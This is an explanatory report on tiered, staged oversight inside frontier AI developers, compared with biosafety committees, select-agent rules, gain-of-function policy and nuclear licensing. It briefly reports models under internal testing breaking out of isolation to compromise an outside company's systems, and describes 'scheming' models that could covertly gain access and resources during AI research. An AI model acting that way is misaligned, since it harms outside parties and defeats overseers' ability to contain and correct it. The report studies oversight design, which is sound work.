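# Staged oversight inside AI developers and what it can borrow from other dual-use fields

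## What is staged oversight inside an AI developer?

Staged oversight is review that becomes stricter as the work becomes more dangerous and is repeated at set points in a project. Biologists know it from biosafety levels, which determine how a laboratory must handle a given microbe. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have been setting up their own versions since about 2023. They grade a model by the harm it could do, set safeguards for each grade, and name people who must review the work before it continues. Many publish these rules as a safety framework, a policy on thresholds, safeguards and decision-making for severe risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

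Staged oversight exists because frontier AI is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers in 2022 modified an AI system for designing non-toxic drug molecules so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. The dangerous ability appeared in the laboratory, and the people running the experiment were the first who could have known about it.

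### One model, from plan to release

An imaginary model called Larch begins as a plan, with a computing budget, a body of data, and a forecast of the finished model's abilities based on smaller models the company trained earlier. The company could place a gate at this stage, which is a point that a project may not pass until a named person or body has approved it. The reviewers would have only the forecast and no model to test, but the company could still change the plan easily.

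Pretraining comes next. A training run is one continuous process of computing a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In pretraining, they are computed from data, much of it text. The run can take months, and engineers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. They can test each one, so a gate could be placed at any checkpoint as well as at the end. At this stage Larch mostly continues text and does little on its own, but it is already a file that somebody could steal.

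In reinforcement learning, Larch attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Many of the tasks involve writing and running code, so Larch acts on real computers during training, and a flaw in its containment matters well before anyone decides to deploy it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a gate at this stage, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's aspiration was for this documentation to amount to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular activity is acceptably safe. It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

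The company then starts using Larch itself. This is called internal deployment, and it often begins before the public has access to a model. Some of this use is mundane, but some of it shapes the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and safety research among the "privileged tasks". The internal copy may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers eventually get. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, think it likely that companies will use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. A gate at public release would never apply to a model that is never released.

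Public release is the last and most familiar point on the route. The company can open access gradually, or keep Larch on its own servers and let customers send requests, so that it can still withdraw the model later. If it publishes the parameters for download, it can't take them back. Developers keep training models after release, so they face the same questions again with each new version.

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided this life cycle into three stages, with different safeguards for each. During research the company contains models in sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated from other systems. During internal deployment it tests alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and monitors behaviour closely. After external deployment it also has to guard against misuse by customers. Testing doesn't fit neatly into these stages,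 because evaluators often run a model with reduced safeguards to measure its full capabilities, and they may do so before it is deployed even internally. A company that required review only at deployment would leave that work unreviewed.

### Tiers, deciders and a register

More dangerous models need stricter gates, so companies sort models into tiers. Each tier is a level of danger with a fixed set of safeguards, and it can determine when the safeguards begin as well as how strong they are. A model moves to a higher tier when it reaches a capability threshold, which is a stated ability such as finding and exploiting serious flaws in well-defended software. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches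 Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

Tiers are attractive because the company chooses its safeguards before a launch date and a great deal of money depend on the choice. Someone still has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the evidence can be unclear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "preliminary evidence" that an upcoming model might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI applied its strictest security controls on that basis, though someone less cautious could have waited given the same evidence.

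Tiers need a committee or an officer to apply them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

None of these people can review work they don't know about. A large developer has many training runs and tests going at once, and a team that thinks its project is harmless may not mention it to anyone. A register is a list of planned and running work. Each entry might give the model, its tier, the person responsible and the approvals so far. Registration means recording planned work with an internal or outside body before it begins, and does not by itself require approval. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which the company described in November 2026, is something like a register for work already under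 way. It is a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and it can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

### From recording to vetoing

If a company announces that its safety committee "reviewed" Larch, an outsider has learned very little. Suppose the training team wants to start reinforcement learning next Monday and the committee thinks the sandbox is too weak. What happens on Monday depends on the committee's powers:

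- If it can only record, it enters the run in the register, perhaps with a note of its worry. The run starts.
- If the team has a duty to notify it, the committee learns of the run in time to raise the alarm. The run still starts, unless someone with more power steps in.
- If it can advise, it examines the plan and recommends a stronger sandbox. An executive decides, and may turn the recommendation down.
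- If the run needs its approval, nothing starts until the committee agrees.
- If it has a veto, it can stop the run even when everyone else wants to go ahead.

Approval and veto are easy to confuse because a committee can block the run with either, but they differ when the committee doesn't act. If it is overworked, or nobody has told it about the run, work that needs approval waits, while work subject only to a veto proceeds. The two combine when every member of a group must approve, since each member then has a veto.

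Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group gives advice that the company's leadership can overrule. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the September 2026 training guidelines let any member of a panel of senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, veto a training run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice at that point. The panel's members have more power than the advisory group, but they are no more independent because they are also company executives.

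*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the policy, argues for vetoes by citing the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers could advise against the launch but could not block it, and the people who decided were under political pressure. The commentary proposes requiring four separate groups to sign off before development continues past a checkpoint, and letting each group halt work in an emergency. It's a good proposal, but the Challenger case only partly supports it. The engineers' employer, a NASA contractor, first recommended against launching. Its managers then reversed the recommendation under pressure from NASA, so they probably would not have used a veto.

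### Harms that can arise before release

Staged oversight in AI is aimed at severe harms, and most safety frameworks share similar core concerns. One is that someone misuses the model to make a biological or chemical weapon or to mount a cyberattack. Another is that someone steals the model's parameters and can then run it without the developer's monitoring and restrictions. A third is that the model itself acts against its developer's intent. Stix and colleagues concentrate on "scheming" systems, which covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They worry that a company might unknowingly use such a system for AI research, where it could gain access and resources while influencing later models.

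Misuse by the public mostly has to wait for release, but the other dangers can arise earlier. A thief can steal a checkpoint as soon as there is one worth having, an employee can misuse an internal model that no customer has ever seen, and a model can act against instructions in any setting where it has tools. The last of these has already happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use, leading the company to pause access. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts a more serious case from the same year, in which models under internal testing broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

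Hugging Face could at least see what happened on its own machines. Until a harm reaches outside systems, the model exists only on the developer's computers, the developer holds the logs, and outsiders often don't know the model exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies have become more open about external releases, but that far less is known about how they decide on internal deployment. In 2025, Stix and colleagues had gone further, writing that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". They relied on public documents, which could not rule out unpublished procedures, and for OpenAI at least their judgement is now out of date.

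### Why put the oversight inside the company?

The argument for oversight inside the developer is that its staff know how they trained the model, which tests it failed and what odd behaviour they have noticed in daily use. They can examine versions that outsiders aren't allowed to use, and a company will show its own reviewers trade secrets that it would keep from a regulator. They also control the machines, so they can probably act faster than a government office could. When monitoring at OpenAI flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

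The basic objection is that the company judges its own work. It writes the thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them, and it loses money and time to competitors if a model has. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this competitive pressure as a source of catastrophic risk in its own right, since it can push companies to deploy unsafe systems even though nobody benefits from the result. The company can also rewrite the rules. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". It also quoted others who objected that persuasion had disappeared from the list of dangers. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers. OpenAI made both decisions itself, though it may have had good reasons for them.

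Developers have their own reasons to be careful, since a company would be hurt if its model were stolen or attacked its customers. But a company bears all the losses from a delay and only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it is likely to invest less in safety than the public would want. OpenAI itself does not claim that companies can manage alone. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief of global affairs, asked for mandatory national safety requirements. The objection is a strong reason not to rely on internal oversight alone, but a much weaker reason to do without it, because an outside inspector would still depend on the developer's tests and logs, and on someone inside the company who can stop the run.

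### Four tests

Whether an oversight arrangement can work depends on four questions about the reviewer, who may be a committee, an officer or an outside assessor. A bad answer to any one of them can be enough to let a dangerous project through.

A reviewer can see a problem only if tests can detect it and the information reaches the right person. Before August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal deployments and training runs it considered riskiest, and some work in which models used tools went unmonitored. Staff can also lack information. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*) that information about safety procedures was so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its word.

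Whether a reviewer can stop the work depends on what power the reviewer has, which can range from recording to vetoing, and on the gates at which that power applies. For example, a veto over public release gives the reviewer no control over a training run.

Reviewers need enough independence to use that authority. Their independence depends partly on who appoints them, who sets their pay, and whether someone who blocks a valuable project can still have a career at the company. Written rules are only weak evidence of independence. A record of cases where a reviewer said no and the decision stood would be better evidence.

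A reviewer needs time to act. Before a gate, that means enough days to test the model and argue about the results. Obsolete cited a *Financial Times* report from spring 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days; a company spokesperson replied that its practices remained "really rigorous" and suggested that the description was unfair. Once a model is running, the reviewer may have only minutes, in which case much depends on what happens by default if nobody answers the alarm.

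## How do other dual-use fields grade and approve dangerous work?

Biologists began grading their own experiments in the 1970s, soon after they learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues asked laboratories around the world to postpone some of these experiments. Nobody knew whether a harmless gut bacterium would stay harmless once it carried, for example, a gene from a tumour virus. The following February about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

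The scientists decided to match precautions to risk, so they graded experiments as minimal, low, moderate or high risk and gave each grade its own containment. The containment was partly physical, such as cabinets that draw air away from the person using them, and partly biological, which meant using weakened strains that could barely survive outside the laboratory. The scientists thought a few experiments were too dangerous for any containment then available, including those that used more than ten litres of culture to make something potentially harmful.

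The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into the NIH Guidelines in June 1976. It has revised them many times since, often loosening them as experience accumulated, and the current version dates from April 2024. Despite their name, the Guidelines are mandatory for some institutions. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), any institution with NIH funding for recombinant research must follow them in all its recombinant work, whoever pays for it. A company with no NIH money can choose whether to follow them, unless it works somewhere like Cambridge, Massachusetts, which wrote them into local law.

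### Classes of experiment

The scientist in charge of a project, known as the principal investigator, makes the first attempt at classifying it. The Guidelines have six classes, labelled III-A to III-F, which lead to four kinds of treatment:

- Classes III-A and III-B need approval from both NIH and the institution's own committee before work starts. Class III-A covers giving a microbe resistance to a drug when it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally, provided that, in the wording of MIT's *NIH Guidelines Cheat Sheet* (2013), this "could compromise the ability to control disease agents". Class III-B includes work with genes for extremely potent toxins, which NIH defines by a lethal dose.
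- Classes III-C and III-D need the committee's approval before work starts, but not NIH's. Class III-C covers putting recombinant genetic material into human research participants, which NIH also reviewed until 2019. Class III-D covers most work that modifies disease-causing organisms, many experiments on animals and plants, and cultures of more than ten litres.
- Class III-E needs registration as the work starts. The investigator files the same kind of document as for III-D, and the committee still reviews it, but nobody has to wait for the answer. Making some kinds of low-risk genetically modified mice falls here.
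- Class III-F is exempt. It includes a great deal of everyday molecular biology, such as moving harmless genes into standard laboratory strains of bacteria.

The registration document is a short list of the source of the DNA, the inserted sequence, the organism that will receive it, any protein the researchers hope to produce, and the containment they propose. Most of these facts are available before the experiment begins, so the committee can usually use the document to assign the class without predicting the result. Class III-A experiments are harder to classify because someone has to judge whether a new resistance would matter to medicine or farming.

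A researcher who classifies a project too low might never send the registration form. The University of Oregon tells its scientists, "If you are unsure in which category your experiments fall, register them." Registering takes some paperwork, but it gives the committee a chance to correct a wrong classification. The rule doesn't catch mistakes by researchers who are sure of their classification.

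### The committee and the biosafety officer

Research institutions review this work through an institutional biosafety committee. The committee must have at least five members who together can judge the safety of recombinant experiments. At least two must have no other connection to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. If the institution works with modified animals or plants, the committee also needs members with the relevant expertise. Nobody may take part in approving a project they are involved in or have a direct financial interest in, except to answer the committee's questions.

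The outside members are a minority on any committee, and NIH gives them no veto. The institution appoints them, as it does every other member. But they attend the meetings where the committee makes its decisions, and they receive the same documents as the scientists. Since June 2025, NIH has also published the membership lists of registered committees and expected institutions to post approved minutes online, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes.

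The committee decides whether a project may start and what containment it needs. It also reviews continuing work periodically and must approve significant changes. Under the current rules, it needs the agency's approval to lower the containment level for any project, according to a comparison by NIH (2026).

Committees meet only occasionally, so a biosafety officer does much of the daily work. An institution must appoint one if it does recombinant research at either of the two highest containment levels or grows more than ten litres of culture, and the officer sits on the committee. The officer's duties include inspecting laboratories, advising researchers, planning for spills and exposures, and reporting violations, such as researchers ignoring the agreed precautions, to the committee and the institution.

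Institutions must report significant problems, violations and research-related accidents or illnesses to NIH within 30 days. They must immediately report a clear exposure at biosafety level 2, or a clear or potential exposure at level 3 or 4. If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end funding for the project, do the same to the institution's other recombinant research, or require NIH approval for future projects. Because these penalties can also affect people who had nothing to do with the violation, colleagues and administrators have a reason to care about one another's compliance.

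These rules may change soon. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the Guidelines with a policy covering biohazards more generally, including unmodified germs that cause human disease. The Guidelines currently apply to experiments with such germs only if they use recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The proposed policy would no longer cover modified plants.

The draft would also make some reviews lighter. NIH currently forbids committees to delegate their decisions, but the draft would let one or a few members approve listed kinds of lower-risk work for the whole committee. Institutions would have to post all incident reports publicly, but would no longer send the less serious ones to NIH. The comment period closed on 19 October, and in late November Harvard Medical School still listed the draft as under consideration, so the 2024 Guidelines remain in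 force.

### Biosafety levels

An experiment's class determines who must approve it, and its biosafety level determines the precautions. Each of the four levels adds to the precautions of the one below.

| Level | Example of an agent | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Open bench, hand-washing, basic training |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, biohazard signs, safety cabinets for work that may create splashes or airborne droplets |
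| 3 | Cultures of the tuberculosis bacterium | Safety cabinets for all work with the live agent, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward |
| 4 | Ebola virus | An isolated zone with sealed cabinets or full-body suits supplied with air |

The University of Oregon's *Safety Considerations* explains that NIH separately grades microbes into four risk groups according to their potential effect on a healthy adult. Risk Group 1 agents are not associated with disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often treat or prevent. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease that doctors may be able to treat or prevent. Risk Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease that doctors usually can't treat or prevent.

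Risk groups and biosafety levels often have the same number, but a risk group describes the agent, while a biosafety level describes the laboratory and how people behave in it. To get from a risk group to a biosafety level, researchers assess the risks of both the agent and the procedure. For the agent, they consider how it spreads, how small a dose can infect someone, how long it survives on a surface, and whether there is a vaccine. For the procedure, they consider that spinning, shaking and spraying can all put droplets in the air, needles can break skin, and a larger volume makes a spill worse. A biosafety specialist or the committee reviews the level and any extra precautions they choose.

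The containment a lab needs depends on the procedure as well as the organism. For tuberculosis, federal biosafety guidance allows staff to handle patient samples at biosafety level 2 if they avoid steps that create airborne droplets. Growing the bacterium in culture calls for level 3, because cultures contain far more of it and a person can catch the disease by breathing it in. A dangerous agent may need less containment once researchers have reliably inactivated it.

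The levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual published by NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The manual is advisory, although funders and regulators use it as a standard. No US agency licenses all level 3 laboratories. Whether federal inspectors visit one depends mostly on which biological agents it holds and who funds its work.

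### How one change moves an experiment up

Suppose a student makes bacteria glow green by putting a jellyfish gene for a fluorescent protein into *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories have used for decades and that doesn't normally colonise the human gut. She grows a small flask of it. The experiment is exempt under the NIH Guidelines, and level 1 precautions are enough.

Her supervisor then suggests using *Salmonella*, so that they can watch the bacteria enter cells. The gene, the flask and the method stay the same, but *Salmonella* is in Risk Group 2, so the experiment moves from exempt to class III-D. The student must register it and wait for the committee's approval, and will probably work at biosafety level 2.

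Changing the volume can have a similar effect. If the student goes back to K-12 but wants to grow 20 litres of it, the exemption no longer applies and the committee must approve the work first. The bacterium is as harmless as before, but a spill would release much more of it. Anyone can check the planned volume against the ten-litre limit, which comes from Asilomar.

### Select agents

The NIH Guidelines apply as a condition of funding, but the Federal Select Agent Program applies to anyone in the United States who possesses certain dangerous agents, including private companies. Violations can bring criminal penalties. In 1995, a man named Larry Wayne Harris obtained plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection, and the next year Congress passed a law controlling transfers of such agents. Congress extended the controls to possession after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians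 and journalists in 2001.

The CDC runs the programme together with the Department of Agriculture. The two agencies maintain a list of about sixty agents and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. A laboratory that wants to hold one must pass through several steps:

1. It registers, naming the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who needs access. It also appoints a "responsible official" with the authority to make the organisation comply.
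2. It writes plans for security, biosafety and emergencies.
3. The FBI checks each person on the list for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction. Approval lasts for up to three years.
4. Federal inspectors can examine the site before the agencies issue a certificate, which also lasts for up to three years.

A laboratory may not hold a select agent until the government has approved its registration. This is stricter than registration under class III-E of the NIH Guidelines, where a researcher can start work as soon as they file the form. The laboratory also needs separate approval for each transfer from another laboratory and for certain experiments, including some that make a select agent resistant to drugs.

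The agencies apply stricter rules to Tier 1 agents, which they consider most open to deliberate misuse. These include Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Employers must assess whether a person is suitable before granting access, and must keep assessing them afterwards.

The responsible official has every registered room inspected each year. Federal inspectors also visit, and can come without warning. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release. The government can suspend or revoke a registration, and the statute sets fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation. Someone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registration can go to prison for up to five years.

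A list makes enforcement simpler, since an inspector can compare the freezer's contents with the certificate. But a list is always somewhat out of date, and a researcher can make an unlisted organism more dangerous. The US government has tried to address that problem with a separate policy on research.

### Dual-use research and the policy of July 2026

Even a laboratory with excellent containment can produce results that others could use to cause harm. US officials call the most worrying examples "dual-use research of concern". The issue became urgent in 2011, when two research groups reported adapting H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. In 2012 the government introduced a policy requiring extra review for any project that involved one of 15 agents and might produce one of seven effects, such as making an agent more transmissible.

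Further policies followed in 2014 and 2017. In May 2024 the Biden administration merged them into a broader one, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days. The order also directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that makes a biological agent more harmful. NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspended the rest, according to a notice the University of Maine passed on to its researchers.

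The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, supersedes the 2024 policy and its predecessors. It replaces the list of agents with a two-part definition. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it resist treatment, changing the range of species it can infect and recreating an extinct agent.

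The government will not fund research that meets this definition. It can fund "potential" gain-of-function research after an independent review. Research falls into this category if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it to lead to one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". They don't have to be confident that the outcome will happen, but one that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count.

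A proposal goes through the following process:

1. The principal investigator decides whether the definition applies and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it may apply, the investigator and an institutional review entity carry out an initial analysis of risks and benefits. This entity needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflicts of interest. The government encourages institutions to include members of the local community but doesn't require it.
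3. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
4. The funding agency checks the attestation. If it is considering the project for funding, it asks the institution for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
5. A single national review body examines the material, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation. The funding agency makes the decision.

The plan has to show how the researchers will modify the experiment to keep it outside the prohibited category. They can't get permission for prohibited work by adding better locks and filters, whereas the NIH Guidelines often allow a dangerous experiment in a sufficiently secure laboratory.

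Biologists don't always know what a modified organism will do until they have made it, so the review continues after the research is funded. The institution checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan. If the work unexpectedly looks as though it may meet the definition of prohibited research, the investigator must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

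The policy depends almost entirely on the investigator's initial judgment of whether the definition applies. Someone who wants a grant has a reason to decide that it doesn't, and the wording leaves room for honest disagreement. The policy includes some safeguards. Funding agencies must look for projects that investigators missed, and the national body may randomly audit up to a quarter of negative attestations each year. If an attestation is false, the institution can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

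The ban applies to federal funding and doesn't make the research illegal. Institutions that receive federal money must look for relevant projects funded by others and report them every year. Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require further legislation. The ban also excludes purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, but it covers proposals to build an organism designed on a computer.

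Much of this system was still not in place in late 2026. The government gave itself until mid-October to set up the national body and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to create their review entities. In late November, Harvard Medical School listed no NIH guidance on the policy. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), stated that projects already flagged would stay paused until NIH's requirements were in place. The 2024 policy is gone, its successor is only partly working, and the projects that officials worry about most must wait by default. The select agent rules continue unchanged.

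### Grading nuclear hazards

Nuclear regulators use a "graded approach", which the International Atomic Energy Agency describes as making controls proportionate to the likelihood and possible consequences of losing control. A hospital with a sealed radiation source, a small university reactor and a power station all need oversight, but demanding the same analysis from each would be wasteful.

The US Department of Energy, which owns many nuclear laboratories and weapons sites, grades its facilities by how far significant harm from an accident could spread. In Category 1 the harm could extend beyond the site boundary, in Category 2 it could spread across the site, and in Category 3 it would stay close to the accident. The contractor that runs a facility works out its category, largely from the quantity and type of radioactive material, and writes a safety analysis in proportion to the hazard,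 which the department must approve. Because the department both owns and regulates most of these places, this is partly internal oversight.

An outside body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), regulates commercial power reactors. Under its traditional two-step process, a company first applies for a construction permit by submitting information about the site and a preliminary safety analysis, which can leave some design details open. NRC staff review the application, a standing committee of outside experts gives advice, and the NRC holds a public hearing. The permit allows the company to build the reactor but not to run it.

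The company then applies for an operating licence, with a final analysis that describes the plant as designed and built. Once licensed, it loads fuel and tests the reactor at low power before raising the output in steps. The NRC has much better evidence for this decision than it had for the permit, but the decision comes after the company has spent billions of dollars, when a refusal would be very costly. Since 1989 the NRC has also offered a combined licence that settles most questions before construction. The company must still prove to the NRC that the finished plant meets criteria agreed in advance before it can load fuel. These procedures may change, because an executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to overhaul its regulations and decide on new reactors within 18 months.

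Operators also make thousands of changes to a plant over its life, and the NRC doesn't approve each one. The operator compares a proposed change with eight criteria, such as whether it would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident. If the change meets any of them, the operator needs the NRC's permission. Otherwise it can go ahead, but it must keep its reasoning on file and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. NRC inspectors stationed at each operating plant can read the files, and the NRC can fine an operator, order a shutdown or revoke the licence.

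### Where safety cases came from

Histories of the safety case usually begin in Britain. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and released radioactive material across the surrounding countryside. Parliament passed a licensing law two years later, and British operators came to justify their plants' safety in writing to a government inspectorate. Other industries adopted the idea after their own disasters. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator produce a safety case.

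In a nuclear safety case, an operator might claim that it can keep a reactor cool if the site loses grid power. It argues that several diesel generators are available and that any one of them could run the pumps. Its evidence includes test records, fuel supplies and the generators' failure rates. A reviewer can challenge the argument as well as the evidence. If all the generators are in the same basement, one flood could disable them together, however well each had performed in tests. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima plant.

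The British system requires the operator to justify more than a detailed rulebook would. The operator has to show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, meaning that the money, time and effort needed for further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. It can propose an unusual design if it can defend the choice. The regulator needs enough expertise to recognise a weak defence even when it is long.

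The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear regulator, attaches 36 standard conditions to a nuclear site licence. They require safety cases at every phase from design to decommissioning. Where appropriate, the operator must divide construction and commissioning into stages, and the regulator can require its consent before work moves from one stage to the next. It can do the same for later modifications and experiments, which the operator classifies by their importance to safety. The regulator therefore concentrates on the most important approvals and leaves the rest to the operator.

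The licence conditions also require each operator to have a nuclear safety committee, which considers the most important proposals but can only advise. An operator that intends to reject the committee's advice must notify the regulator and give its reasons, so managers can't quietly overrule the committee.

The table sets out who holds each power in these systems.

| System | Who classifies the work | Who approves it | Who inspects | Main sanctions |
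|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | The principal investigator, with the committee checking | The institution's committee; NIH as well for classes III-A and III-B | The biosafety officer; NIH can visit | Loss of funding, or a requirement for NIH to approve future projects |
| Select agents | The CDC and the Department of Agriculture, through a list | The same two agencies, after FBI checks on staff | Federal inspectors, plus yearly internal inspections | Loss of registration, fines, prison |
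| July 2026 policy on high-risk research | The investigator and institution, with the funding agency checking | The funding agency, on the national review body's recommendation; it may not fund prohibited work | The institution's review entity; the national body can audit attestations | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |
| US power reactors | The NRC through its rules; the operator for changes to a plant | The NRC; the operator for minor changes | NRC inspectors stationed at the plant | Fines, shutdown orders, loss of licence |
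| British nuclear sites | The operator, under arrangements the regulator oversees | The regulator at the stages it specifies; the operator elsewhere | The regulator | Enforcement notices, shutdown directions, prosecution |

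## How well have internal safety committees worked in those fields?

American institutions have used internal committees to review genetic engineering since 1976 and animal experiments since the mid-1980s. Researchers have mostly studied these committees' membership, paperwork and decisions. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) found only 19 empirical papers on animal committees and concluded that almost nothing was known about how well they protect animals. Milford and colleagues searched again for papers published between December 2012 and June 2024 and found twelve, all on how the committees reach decisions. The evidence on whether internal review prevents harm is therefore largely indirect.

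### Would another committee make the same decision?

The best test of committees' consistency comes from animal research. US institutions that use federal money to experiment on vertebrates must have an animal care and use committee, which must approve each research plan. As on biosafety committees, most reviewers are the researcher's colleagues. They focus on how much the animals will suffer and whether the science justifies it.

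Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, recruited a random sample of 50 committees. Each supplied three protocols on animal behaviour it had recently reviewed, making 150 in all. The researchers removed details that identified the scientists or their institution, then sent each protocol to another committee in the study for a second decision. They also asked the second committee's members to rate the protocol individually.

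According to Herzog's public lecture *The Animal Research Controversy* (2013), a second committee reviewing the same animal research protocols reached a different decision 79% of the time. The 21% agreement was not detectably higher than if the second committees' decisions had been assigned to the protocols at random.

Most of the disagreements must have been about whether a protocol needed more work rather than whether to reject it, because committees can also ask for changes or more information, and the second committees rejected only 17 protocols outright. The first committees had approved 16 of those 17. However, *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that the first committees approved 98% of all their protocols, so any 17 chosen at random would probably have included 16 or 17 that they had approved.

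A high agreement rate can be meaningless. By the same arithmetic, two committees that each approve nine protocols in ten at random, without reading them, will agree 82% of the time.

The second committees were harsher overall. *Reports and comments*, a journal's digest of animal welfare research, notes that Plous and Herzog acknowledged this and found it didn't fully explain their result. It may have been easier to criticise a stranger's protocol than a colleague's, and the second committee presumably couldn't ask the researcher to explain a confusing paragraph. Still, the reviewers found serious faults in 61% of the protocols, such as poor design or an unconvincing reason for using so many animals. Nearly all of these protocols had already passed review.

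Members of the same committee also disagreed about a protocol's clarity, design and scientific value. They agreed about how much pain to expect, and Varga points out that this was the only question for which they had detailed criteria. Clear criteria probably help, but members can still disagree about how to apply them. Herzog once asked three members of his university's committee to classify a study that involved drawing blood from sparrows, and each put it in a different federal pain category.

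In an earlier study that Varga reviews, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gave four invented protocols to 32 committees. The committees largely agreed that the experiments needed changes to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about whether the research was justified. Committees may therefore be better at improving an experiment than at deciding whether it should happen.

Neither study tested how consistently a committee judges hazards to people. Biosafety committees might do better, because more of their decisions depend on facts that anyone can check, such as the volume of a culture.

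The committees at 21 leading research institutions weren't very independent. Hansen and colleagues found that, on average, 67% of their members were animal researchers and 10% had no tie to the institution. Animal researchers also held 93% of the chairs. Both of Hansen's co-authors worked for PETA, which campaigns against animal experiments, but the figures come from rosters that the institutions had filed with the government. Hansen and colleagues left to future research whether committees with more outsiders decide differently, so their figures don't show that membership explains the high approval rate.

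### Did the committees meet?

In January 2004, Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked nearly 400 institutions for the minutes of their biosafety committees' last two meetings. The NIH Guidelines require institutions to provide these minutes on request. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005) reports that about four-fifths of universities eventually replied, compared with 45% of biotechnology companies. Only two-thirds of public universities and 57% of private ones produced minutes that showed the committee reviewing research.

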